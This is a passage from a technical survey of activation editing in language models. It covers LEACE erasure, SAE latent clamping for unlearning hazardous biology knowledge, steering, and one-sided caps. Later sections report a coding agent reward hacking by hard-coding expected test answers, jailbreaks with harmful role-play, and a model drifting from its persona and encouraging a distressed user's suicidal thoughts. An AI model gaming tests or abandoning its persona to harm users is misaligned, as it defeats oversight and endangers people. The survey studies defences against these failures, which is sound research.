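All three edits make the class averages equal, so all three satisfy the theorem. LEACE changes the activations least, but it gives half of the concept to texts that had none. If only a tenth of the texts contained the concept, LEACE would move all texts to 5.4. A researcher who wants a model to behave as if the concept were absent should therefore keep LEACE's matrix but replace μ with the average activation of texts without the concept. The guarantee still holds because this change shifts every class average by the same amount.

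Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) proved in *MidSteer* that plain ablation of the difference in means is optimal, and the same as LEACE, if the activations have a mean of zero, equal variance in every direction and no correlations between coordinates.

An experiment by Belrose and colleagues suggests that real language models don't meet these conditions. They erased part-of-speech information at the input to every layer of seven LLaMA and Pythia models. They compared LEACE with spectral attribute removal (SAL), which lacks the constant term and doesn't adjust for correlations. The table below shows how badly each model then predicted text, in bits per byte (lower is better). The last column is for a predictor that uses only token frequencies.

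| Model | No edit | Random directions erased | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

SAL did more damage than the other method in all seven models, and it left the LLaMA models worse than a predictor that ignores context. The missing constant is only one of two differences between the methods, so we can't tell how much of the extra damage it caused. A researcher who had used only SAL would have overestimated how much the models rely on part of speech.

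However, LEACE isn't always better for changing behaviour. In preliminary tests by Marshall and colleagues, more sophisticated erasure methods such as LEACE didn't make control of the model more consistent, and in many cases made it worse.

### What a linear guarantee leaves out

Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to the activations of BERT, an older language model, on short biographies. Linear classifiers could then predict gender no better than chance, while the accuracy of a profession classifier fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The gap between the profession classifier's success rates for men and women, averaged over professions, fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but it rose to 0.158 when they retrained the classifier on the edited activations.

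A dataset can satisfy the theorem's condition while its subsets don't. Suppose one coordinate is +1 for female nurses and male surgeons and −1 for male nurses and female surgeons, with equal numbers in all four groups. The averages for men and women are both zero, so LEACE changes nothing, yet among nurses the coordinate predicts gender perfectly. Ravfogel and colleagues had anticipated this problem and trained each round's classifier on a single, randomly chosen profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) likewise distinguishes erasure over the whole dataset from erasure within each group of the main task.

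If a second coordinate records profession, a nonlinear classifier can recover gender for everyone by multiplying the two coordinates. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a similar two-dimensional example in which a curved boundary still separates the classes after LEACE.

A network's later layers are nonlinear too, so they may rebuild what an edit has removed. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) used LEACE to erase a measure of spatial extent from the residual stream. After one attention block, a linear probe could recover the measure almost as well as without the edit. This is one reason Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech at every layer, fitting each edit to activations that earlier edits had already changed.

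Newer methods try to match the full distributions of the classes, not only their averages. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) search for a projection that does this. Their method worked better when they applied LEACE first, because matching the distributions approximately doesn't guarantee that the averages match. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), three kinds of nonlinear classifier predicted gender from edited biographies with accuracy within 0.6 to 3.1 points of the 53.7% achieved by always guessing the more common gender. Classifiers could still identify the profession 73–75% of the time.

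### Swapping two concepts

A simple way to replace a concept instead of erasing it is to subtract twice the projection, x − 2(d·x)d, which reflects the activation through zero. If the value along d is 5 when the concept is absent and 9 when it is present, this moves the two groups to −5 and −9, far from either starting point. Gaintseva and colleagues derived a version of LEACE that reflects through the overall average instead. If the average is 7, this swaps 5 and 9 as intended.

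Both reflections treat the direction as bipolar, so they swap the two concepts both ways. Gaintseva and colleagues tested this on an image generator by turning horses into motorcycles. With either reflection, the "motorcycle" score on horse prompts rose from 49.1 to about 69. But on motorcycle prompts, the same score fell from 70.7 to about 53, and the "horse" score rose from 51.8 to about 68. A single axis with every picture on one side or the other doesn't fit these concepts, because motorcycles aren't the opposite of horses and most pictures contain neither.

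The paper's method, MidSteer, moves activations only one way. It finds the smallest affine edit that makes activations covary with the label "horse" as they previously did with the label "motorcycle". MidSteer converted horses equally well and left the motorcycle score at 70.7. If the target label is constant, nothing covaries with it, and MidSteer reduces to LEACE.

They also tried to replace toxicity with helpfulness in Llama-2-7B-chat. At the highest strength in their main comparison, MidSteer lowered the toxicity score from 0.371 to 0.281, while the reflection through the average lowered it only to 0.346. The reflection through zero raised it slightly, to 0.380, and reduced the score for preserving unrelated concepts from 8.46 to 3.11 out of 10. The two reflections also treat correlations differently, so reflecting through zero may not be the only cause of the damage.

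### Male, female and neither

The LEACE theorem protects only the distinctions that the labels make. Suppose a network represents "male" as d₁ and "female" as d₂, two perpendicular vectors of length 1, and neutral text is at 0. A researcher who labels texts only as male or female will find the difference in means d₁ − d₂ and remove it. The projection of d₁ onto this direction accounts for half of d₁ − d₂, so

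d₁ − ½(d₁ − d₂) = ½(d₁ + d₂).

The same calculation sends d₂ to the same point, while neutral text stays at 0. If "male" and "female" are true opposites, d₁ and −d₁, removing the line between them sends male, female and neutral text to 0. In the table, the first coordinate is the amount of d₁. The second is the amount of d₂ when the features are separate and is unused when they are opposites.

| Text | Separate features, before | After | True opposites, before | After |
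|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | (1, 0) | (½, ½) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Female | (0, 1) | (½, ½) | (−1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Neutral | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

With separate features, no classifier can distinguish male text from female text after the edit, but a linear classifier can still distinguish gendered text from neutral text perfectly, because the sum of the two coordinates is still 1 for gendered text and 0 for neutral text. A text about both a man and a woman, at (1, 1), doesn't move, so it remains distinguishable from a text about only one of them.

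The earlier notation covers intermediate cases. The vectors from neutral text to the two poles are x + y and x − y. If x and y are perpendicular, removing y leaves both poles at x, the part they share and neutral text lacks. A classifier could therefore still tell a review from a timetable after the difference between praise and blame is erased. In the embedding model that Lyngbaek and colleagues studied, neutral sentences were not on the line between negative and positive ones, so some of the information that separates both poles from neutral text would probably survive.

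Labelling neutral text as a third class solves the problem, because the theorem then requires the averages for male, female and neutral text all to be equal. LEACE removes two dimensions if the three averages span a plane, and only one if they lie on a line. In general, it removes at most one fewer dimension than there are classes. For the 18 parts of speech, it removed 17 dimensions from BERT's activations, while 20 rounds of null-space projection removed 360 and classifiers could still predict the part of speech better than chance.

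Even with three labels, LEACE moves every class to the overall average, which isn't neutral. If each class makes up a third of the data, that average is (⅓, ⅓), so neutral texts acquire a little of both genders. Using the neutral average as the reference point instead moves all three classes to (0, 0) with the same guarantee, but the average change is larger.

The number of dimensions that LEACE removes is also a rough test of whether a concept has one axis. Noise will always push three estimated averages slightly off a line, so a researcher should look at how far the neutral average lies from the line through the other two, as well as count the dimensions. The neutral texts again need to match the others in topic and style.

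Ravfogel and colleagues used three classes for gender in GloVe, as did Saillenfest and Lemberger. After Saillenfest and Lemberger's edit, which kept 125 dimensions, a nonlinear classifier's accuracy was 51.8% for male against female (chance is 50%) and 36.3% for all three classes (chance is 33.3%). The edit therefore removed nearly all of the three-way distinction, while the correlation between the word vectors' similarities and human ratings fell moderately, from 0.70 to 0.64.

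We can't tell from these results whether gender is one axis or two features, because the edits erased all three classes together. The researchers also assumed that zero is the neutral value when they chose neutral words. Ravfogel and colleagues counted a word as neutral if its projection onto "he" minus "she" was close to zero, and the other dataset used a similar rule. A word strongly associated with both men and women would also score near zero and count as neutral. To measure what two-class erasure leaves behind, researchers would need to choose neutral words by their meaning, erase only the difference between male and female words, and then test whether a classifier can still pick out the neutral ones.

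Sometimes the surviving information is worth keeping. A model that has lost all information about gender can't identify whom "she" refers to. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) therefore adds to LEACE the condition that the edit leave covariance with a second label unchanged, while still removing all covariance with the unwanted label. In language models, this edit changed stereotyped associations while preserving factual information about gender.

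### Erasing birds along with the law

Two-class erasure removes too little when the two classes have separate directions, and too much when an unrelated concept lies at the other end of the line, as in the law-and-birds example. Choosing a better reference point doesn't fix the second problem, because the affine edit also gives the lease and the heron the same projection, whether that is 0 or 5.

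Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden not Deleted*, measured this loss in small autoencoders that compressed 16 features into four dimensions. Each feature was present in a random 10% of inputs, with a value between 0.2 and 1. The researchers fixed the directions of features A and B to be exactly opposite, then tried to erase B. The table gives averages over 30 networks. In the middle column, 0.5 means that the network's output for B predicts whether B is present no better than chance, and 1 means that it predicts this perfectly.

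| Edit | Detection of B | Squared error for A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.853 | 0.0203 |
| Remove B's direction | 0.499 | 0.0457 |
| LEACE | 0.502 | 0.0440 |
| Retrain the output for B to stay near zero | 0.504 | 0.0203 |

Both erasure methods hid B and more than doubled the error for A. Given the input distribution, a network that always output zero for A would have an expected error of about 0.041. The erasure therefore removed all the useful information about A.

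Retraining the output avoided this loss because the output layer is nonlinear and can ignore one half of a line. Setting an SAE latent for one end to zero also relies on a nonlinear layer's ability to do this. But retraining spared A only because it hid B from the output without erasing it from the compressed activations. In a larger set of 100 such networks, restoring a single constant in the output layer raised the detection of B from 0.505 to 0.815.

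Linear methods have more room when the two directions aren't exact opposites. If the cosine between them is ρ, removing B's direction leaves a fraction 1 − ρ² of A's squared length, which is 75% at −0.5 and 19% at −0.9. A slanted projection can preserve A completely, but Samanta and colleagues proved that it must then stretch some other activations by a factor of at least

1/√(1 − ρ²).

This factor is about 1.2 at −0.5, 2.3 at −0.9 and 7.1 at −0.99. At −1, no linear edit can both preserve A and remove B. The method that protects a second label has the same limit, because it can't both keep and delete the same line.

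A researcher has to find the second meaning before protecting it. The usual check for legal language compares legal texts with a general sample, and if birds appear in 1% of that sample, losing the information about them will hardly change the average score. Reading the texts at the far end of a direction before removing it is therefore worthwhile. It is uncertain how often this would reveal a second meaning, because the blinded audit examined autoencoder latents, not directions that researchers had chosen to erase.

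## What happens when a feature is set to zero, held below a limit or made negative?

Ablating the law-and-birds direction erases both concepts, but a researcher using a standard sparse autoencoder (SAE) can set the legal latent to zero without changing the bird latent. Zeroing a latent sometimes changes the model's behaviour very little, so many researchers instead set latents to large negative values, which a standard SAE never produces.

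### The arithmetic of a clamp

Changing an SAE latent from f to c moves the activation by

(c − f)d,

where d is the latent's decoder direction, with length 1. If f is 10, a clamp to 0 moves the activation 10 units and a clamp to −20 moves it 30.

Researchers often apply the clamp only to tokens where the latent is active. The size of the edit then jumps as soon as the latent rises above zero:

| Value before | Distance moved by a clamp to 0 | Distance moved by a clamp to −20 |
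|---|---|---|
| 0 (inactive) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 20.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 30 |

Clamping the latent to −20 moves a token that barely activates it two thirds as far as one that activates it strongly. The edit therefore behaves like a switch, and the encoder determines which tokens it changes.

Zeroing a latent also differs from directional ablation. Suppose two latents have values 10 and 6, and their decoder directions have a dot product of 0.5. If nothing else contributes, the activation's projection onto the first direction is 10 + 3 = 13. Setting the first latent to zero leaves a projection of 3, which comes from the second latent, while directional ablation leaves 0. Clamping the first latent to −3 would also leave 0, and clamping it to −20 would leave −17.

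A researcher can apply a clamp by replacing the activation with the SAE's edited reconstruction, or by adding only the change (c − f)d to the original activation. In *Neuralyzing the Trace*, Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026) recommend the second method because in their experiments the reconstruction error harmed the model before they had removed anything.

The meaning of a negative value depends on the dictionary. *AbsTopK* describes a negative clamp in a conventional SAE as suppressing the concept and a positive clamp as encouraging it. But in a signed SAE, −3 may be a normal value with its own meaning, so clamping the man-and-woman latent to −3 should add "woman" as well as remove "man".

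### Removing hazardous biology knowledge

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, tried to remove knowledge relevant to biological weapons from two small Gemma models. They used WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions, and kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 possible orders of the four options. This left 172 questions for gemma-2b-it.

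Their main example was latent 9163 in the ninth of that model's 18 layers. It responded to text about natural selection, mutation and adaptation, peaking at 10.88 on the hazardous questions and 2.6 on ordinary web text. They tested it on a question about why captive bats carry less antibiotic resistance than bats living near people. The correct answer, A, was that human activity creates selective pressure.

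| Value of latent 9163 | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | A keeps a probability above 99% |
| Down to −5 | Very little change |
| −10 to −15 | A loses probability and C gains it |
| −18 to −20 | C has a probability above 99% |
| Below −20 | Almost no further change |

The damage to the model's predictions on web text stayed very small down to −20, then grew by several orders of magnitude but remained low in absolute terms. Accuracy on unrelated questions didn't fall at any value down to −30.

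The confident answer "C" may reflect the option's position rather than a new belief about bats. The clamp made the model answer wrongly in 19 of the 24 orders, and a model that always chose the third option would be wrong in 18. Farrell and colleagues say they can't yet tell whether the edit destroys information or replaces it. The benchmark is also an imperfect measure of knowledge, because gemma-2b-it answered 39 of the 172 questions correctly in every order without seeing the question.

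The researchers then clamped 10, 20 or 50 latents at once in gemma-2-2b-it and compared the results with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which fine-tunes the model's weights to disrupt its activations on hazardous text and preserve them on other text. When both methods reduced hazardous knowledge by a similar amount, clamping harmed the model's answers to unrelated multiple-choice questions more than RMU did, but harmed its prediction of web text less. In gemma-2b-it, RMU also had the odd side effect of making the model choose "A" on 62% of questions, up from 25%.

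### Opposite, cancellation or disruption?

A large negative value might work because it expresses an opposite, because it cancels the same concept in other latents, or because it disrupts the computation. To test for disruption, Farrell and colleagues kept the original latents as detectors, but when one became active, they made a randomly chosen latent negative instead. This pushed the activation along an unrelated decoder direction.

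In gemma-2-2b-it, random directions removed much less hazardous knowledge than the original ones and damaged the prediction of web text more. In gemma-2b-it, they removed hazardous knowledge just as well as the original ones. The bat example uses gemma-2b-it, so the effect of setting latent 9163 to −20 may have little to do with the meaning of its direction.

The gemma-2b-it result counts against both the idea that the edit adds an opposite concept and the idea that it cancels the original, since a random direction should do neither. Disruption can also explain why the edit caused so little damage elsewhere, because the push applies only to tokens that the latents detect. When the researchers clamped randomly chosen latents that were active on the bat question, some changed the answer, but with large side effects. This fits that explanation, since a poor detector applies the same push to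 a lot of unrelated text.

Natural selection also has no obvious opposite for the model to express. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues, 2025) provides a clearer test. One of its methods, "Refusal Clamp", uses ten latents to detect hazardous biology in gemma-2-2b. When any of them exceeds 0.05, the method sets a different latent, associated with refusal, to −500. The model's accuracy on hazardous questions fell almost to the 25% expected from guessing, whereas it should have become more willing to answer if −500 expressed the opposite of refusal.

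| Method | Accuracy on WMDP-Bio | Accuracy on general questions |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 58.6% | 57.1% |
| RMU | 31.5% | 58.3% |
| Five biology latents clamped to −300 | 29.9% | 55.2% |
| Refusal latent clamped to −500 | 27.2% | 53.5% |

Disruption is the simplest explanation for the last row, since this model produced gibberish when Khoriaty and colleagues attacked it with text designed to extract particular answers. The refusal latent is an imperfect test, though, because its label came from an automatic description and this version of Gemma has no chat training.

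Cancellation remains plausible for gemma-2-2b-it, where the direction mattered. An SAE may spread a concept over several latents, so zeroing one leaves the others active, as in the example with a remaining projection of 3. But for latent 9163, a clamp to −20 would exactly cancel the other contributions only if they added up to 20, almost twice that latent's own peak. Later layers may also respond only to a large change. Ablating the whole direction would help distinguish these explanations, because it removes every latent's contribution along that direction without making the projection negative.

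*ESSI* (Baker, 2026) removes objects from an image generator by multiplying selected latents by zero or a negative number, with the negative values meant to cancel what remains of the object. Baker trains a linear probe on the original activations instead of the latents, so the probe can also detect the object through latents that the edit leaves alone. He then uses the weakest multiplier at which the probe recognises the object in at most 5% of the image patches where it did before.

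This avoids pushing much further than the probe requires, but it doesn't prove that the object is gone. A large enough push against a probe's direction always lowers the probe's score, even if the other latents still carry the concept. Baker notes that later parts of the generator and the text prompt can also restore the object, so the method has to be judged on finished images.

The direction control doesn't prove cancellation either, because later layers in gemma-2-2b-it may respond more strongly to biology directions than to random ones when they process a biology question. The evidence therefore supports disruption in gemma-2b-it and some role for the direction in gemma-2-2b-it, but doesn't show that either model moved toward an opposite.

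### Better detectors

A clamp's side effects depend on where it applies, so a better way of deciding where to apply it could reduce them without changing the negative value. In *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025) decide whether to clamp based on the whole input. Their method measures the share of tokens that activate at least one selected latent. If this share exceeds the 95th percentile for ordinary Wikipedia text, the method sets all the selected latents to a negative value at every token; otherwise it changes nothing.

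In gemma-2-2b-it, this reduced accuracy from 100% to 29.6% on the hazardous biology questions that the model had originally answered correctly. RMU reduced it to 50.0%, and Farrell and colleagues' clamp reduced it to 59.2%. All three kept at least 99% of the accuracy on general questions. The improvement may not come only from the detector, because the new method also chooses its latents differently and, once it flags an input, changes even tokens on which those latents are inactive.

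Muhamed and colleagues justify that choice with a theorem about zeroing. Under its assumptions, a latent's average squared value is proportional to the effect of setting it to zero. But the assumptions cover only values between zero and the latent's observed activation. The method clamps the latent to a large negative value, so the theorem doesn't explain the clamp's effect.

In *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) dropped the negative clamp. Their method, ARIA, uses latents only to detect when a model is about to reveal unwanted knowledge, and then replaces the response with "I don't know". In tests on two models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, it greatly reduced accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions while keeping general accuracy within 1% of the original. Its errors are easy to trace because they occur only when the detector misses unwanted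 knowledge or blocks a harmless answer.

ARIA suggests that much of the benefit of conditional clamping can come from detection alone. Neither ARIA nor clamping removes the knowledge from the network's weights. In *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) used latents to guide changes to the weights. Under four kinds of jailbreak prompt, their model's accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions was 13.59% lower than with SAE clamping and 2.83% lower than with RMU.

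Narrow targets are harder to remove than broad subjects such as biology. Zehavi and colleagues wanted to remove models' knowledge of individual fictional authors but keep knowledge of other authors from the same dataset. An ordinary SAE does this badly because it is trained to reconstruct large variations in the activations, and the information about one author is a small variation. In a Qwen model, the three strongest background directions had about 329 times as much energy (total squared size) as the three strongest directions left in the forget-set activations after the researchers removed that background.

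Their method, SCALPEL, trains an SAE to give similar codes to different descriptions of the same author and different codes to background text. It then edits the activation as

x′ = x − α(f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …),

where the sum covers the selected latents. With α = 1 this removes their contributions, as setting them to zero would. With α = 2, a contribution of 10 becomes −10. Unlike a clamp to −20, the edit shrinks smoothly to nothing as a latent's value approaches zero.

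The ordinary SAE's five most selective latents for each author were on average 1.9 times as active on that author as on the background, compared with 24.5 times for SCALPEL's. SCALPEL suppressed knowledge of the authors with much less damage than the ordinary SAE and was competitive with RMU. Zehavi and colleagues describe SCALPEL as a filter that has to stay in place, because the weights still contain the information.

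### Turning latents up and down

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) added positive and negative multiples of 29 decoder directions to the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet. The directions concerned social bias and political ideology, and the steering factor ranged from −20 to 20. The model's general knowledge stayed largely intact between −5 and 5 for all 29 directions, but fell sharply beyond that range for both signs.

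Within this range, some features behaved as their labels suggested. Moving the "pro-life and anti-abortion stance" feature from −5 to 5 increased the choice of anti-abortion answers by 50%, while the same change in the "left-wing political ideologies" feature reduced it by 47%. Like the slopes in Braun's experiments, these figures combine negative and positive values, so they don't show how much of the effect came from the negative ones.

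Other results were harder to predict. Raising a "gender bias awareness" feature from −5 to 5 increased measured gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%. The pro-life feature changed anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration changed them by only 3.9%. Anthropic had labelled the features from the texts that activated them, and those texts do not necessarily show how a feature affects the output. Anthropic also warned that adding a constant could produce internal states that are "ungrammatical" for the model, and suggested setting features to zero to avoid negative values.

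*The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, a later paper also on social bias, found a further side effect by comparing pretrained and fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but in the fine-tuned ones it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs, a problem that a falling stereotype score can hide.

The safe range that all 29 features shared may also not apply elsewhere. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), which steers with contrastive vectors instead of SAE latents, chooses a separate strength for each behaviour. It looks for the strength that changes the behaviour most while keeping the loss of capability within a fixed limit, then tests that strength on new questions.

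### Limits that leave one end alone

Sometimes we want to remove only high values of a feature. A cap does this with the edit

x′ = x − max(0, d·x − t)d,

where t is the highest projection allowed. It lowers any projection above t to t and leaves everything else unchanged. The RePS training method described earlier used this edit with t = 0. A floor does the reverse, raising any projection below t to t.

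For the invented law-and-birds direction, the options compare as follows:

| Text | Before | Subtract 3d | Ablate | Cap at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lease | 2.9 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Film review | −0.1 | −3.1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Note on herons | −3.0 | −6.0 | 0 | −3.0 |

Only the cap, which isn't a linear edit, removes the law concept without changing the bird concept. It can't recover the bird concept in a lease that protects nesting herons, because the two concepts have already cancelled each other out.

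The limit should be at the neutral point. In the earlier example, where the feature is at 5 when the concept is absent and 9 when it is present, a cap at 0 pushes the feature below the neutral point, as ablation does. A cap at 5 removes the concept without affecting text where the feature is already at 5 or below.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) used caps to stop a coding agent from cheating. They gave Qwen3.5-27B programming tasks with faulty tests, which it could pass only by a trick such as hard-coding the expected answers. Their direction pointed from passages where the model declined to cheat toward passages where it cheated. A cap on this direction therefore limited cheating without pushing the model further toward declining.

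Capping reduced cheating from 27% to 3% or lower without a significant change in how often the model solved the original tasks. However, adding a vector trained by optimisation, which isn't a one-sided edit, worked best. It reduced cheating to zero and raised the solve rate from 75% to 82%. A written instruction against cheating reduced it to 2%, although Meek and colleagues expect instructions to become less reliable in long sessions.

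They also added and subtracted the difference-in-means direction while the model wrote stories in which a character had a reason to lie. Pushing toward cheating made characters lie more, and pushing away from it made them lie less. The second effect was smaller, possibly because there was less lying to remove.

### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) applied a one-sided limit to a model's whole persona. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer questions normally and while playing each of 275 roles. The axis is the average activation for normal answers minus the average for fully played roles. Roles such as consultant, reviewer and evaluator lie toward its positive end, and ghost, bard and hermit toward its negative end.

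The negative end is an average of many characters that differ from the normal Assistant. This resembles a one-sided feature, with "Assistant" at one end and everything else at the other. In one test, the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon role led to more harmful answers. A low projection therefore shows that the model has left its usual persona, but not which one it has adopted.

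Steering toward the negative end still had recognisable effects. A moderate push made the models more likely to adopt a role completely. For example, when Qwen was told to act as a debugger, it stopped calling itself Qwen and introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over ten years of experience. Strong pushes made Llama and Gemma write in a mystical, theatrical style, while Qwen often invented a human biography. So the negative end has some content of its own, but that content differs between models.

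Jailbreaks that told a model to play a harmful character worked 65% to 89% of the time without steering. Steering toward the Assistant made harmful answers much less common, while steering away from it made them only slightly more common.

Their activation capping is a floor in the terms used here, because it sets a minimum for the projection onto the Assistant direction:

x′ = x + max(0, t − d·x)d.

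Reversing the sign of d turns the limit t into a cap on role-playing. The value of t is the 25th percentile of the projections from the models' normal and role-playing answers. Capping a single layer wasn't enough, so the method caps eight layers in Qwen and 16 in Llama.

Capping reduced harmful answers to the jailbreaks by nearly 60% without reducing overall performance on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the limit using these same evaluations, so the reduction may be somewhat smaller on new tasks. They also tried the chosen settings on individual long conversations. In one, Llama drifted away from its usual persona and encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts, and capping mitigated this.

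A limit that doesn't change normal answers in English may change them in other languages. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) repeated the extraction in 31 languages with Qwen3-32B. The cosine with the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili, while two separate English extractions had a cosine of 0.969. On the English axis, the average normal answer was above the English limit in English but below it in the other 30 languages. The limit would therefore change normal answers in those languages too, most strongly in languages with little text on the web.

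Yoo and colleagues measured these positions but did not test how the cap would change the answers. They did test ordinary steering with a jailbreak in nine languages. The rate of harmful help was 51.1% without steering, 22.9% with a strong push toward the Assistant and 57.7% with a somewhat weaker push away from it.

### Operations and feature types

The table below summarizes the operations covered so far, assuming that the neutral point is zero, that d points toward praise, pirate talk or law, and that later layers use the direction accordingly. Strong pushes can also damage the output.

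The effect of setting a feature to zero depends on whether its two opposite ends share a unit. *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (2025) trained a small autoencoder on colours, with one dimension assigned to red. Permanently setting that dimension's weights to zero made the autoencoder worse at reconstructing both red and its opposite, cyan.

| Operation | Bipolar: praise and blame | One-sided: pirate talk | Unrelated ends: law and birds |
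|---|---|---|---|
| Add a multiple of d | Makes text more positive | Adds pirate talk | Adds law and weakens any birds |
| Subtract a multiple of d | Makes text more negative | Weakens any pirate talk; the effect on other text is unpredictable | Weakens any law and adds birds |
| Ablate d | Removes praise and blame | Removes pirate talk | Removes law and birds |
| Set one standard SAE latent to zero | Weakens praise but keeps blame, if each has a latent | Weakens pirate talk; other latents may still carry it | Weakens law but keeps birds, if each has a latent |
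| Clamp the projection to a large negative value in every text | Makes every text negative | Moves every text outside the normal range and may disrupt the model | Puts birds into every text |
| Cap at zero | Removes praise and keeps blame | Removes pirate talk and leaves other text almost unchanged | Removes law and keeps birds |
| Floor at zero | Removes blame and keeps praise | Changes almost nothing | Removes birds and keeps law |
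| Make class averages equal with LEACE | Hides the difference between praise and blame from linear classifiers | Hides whether pirate talk is present, but may leave every text with some of it | Hides whether law is present and also removes birds |
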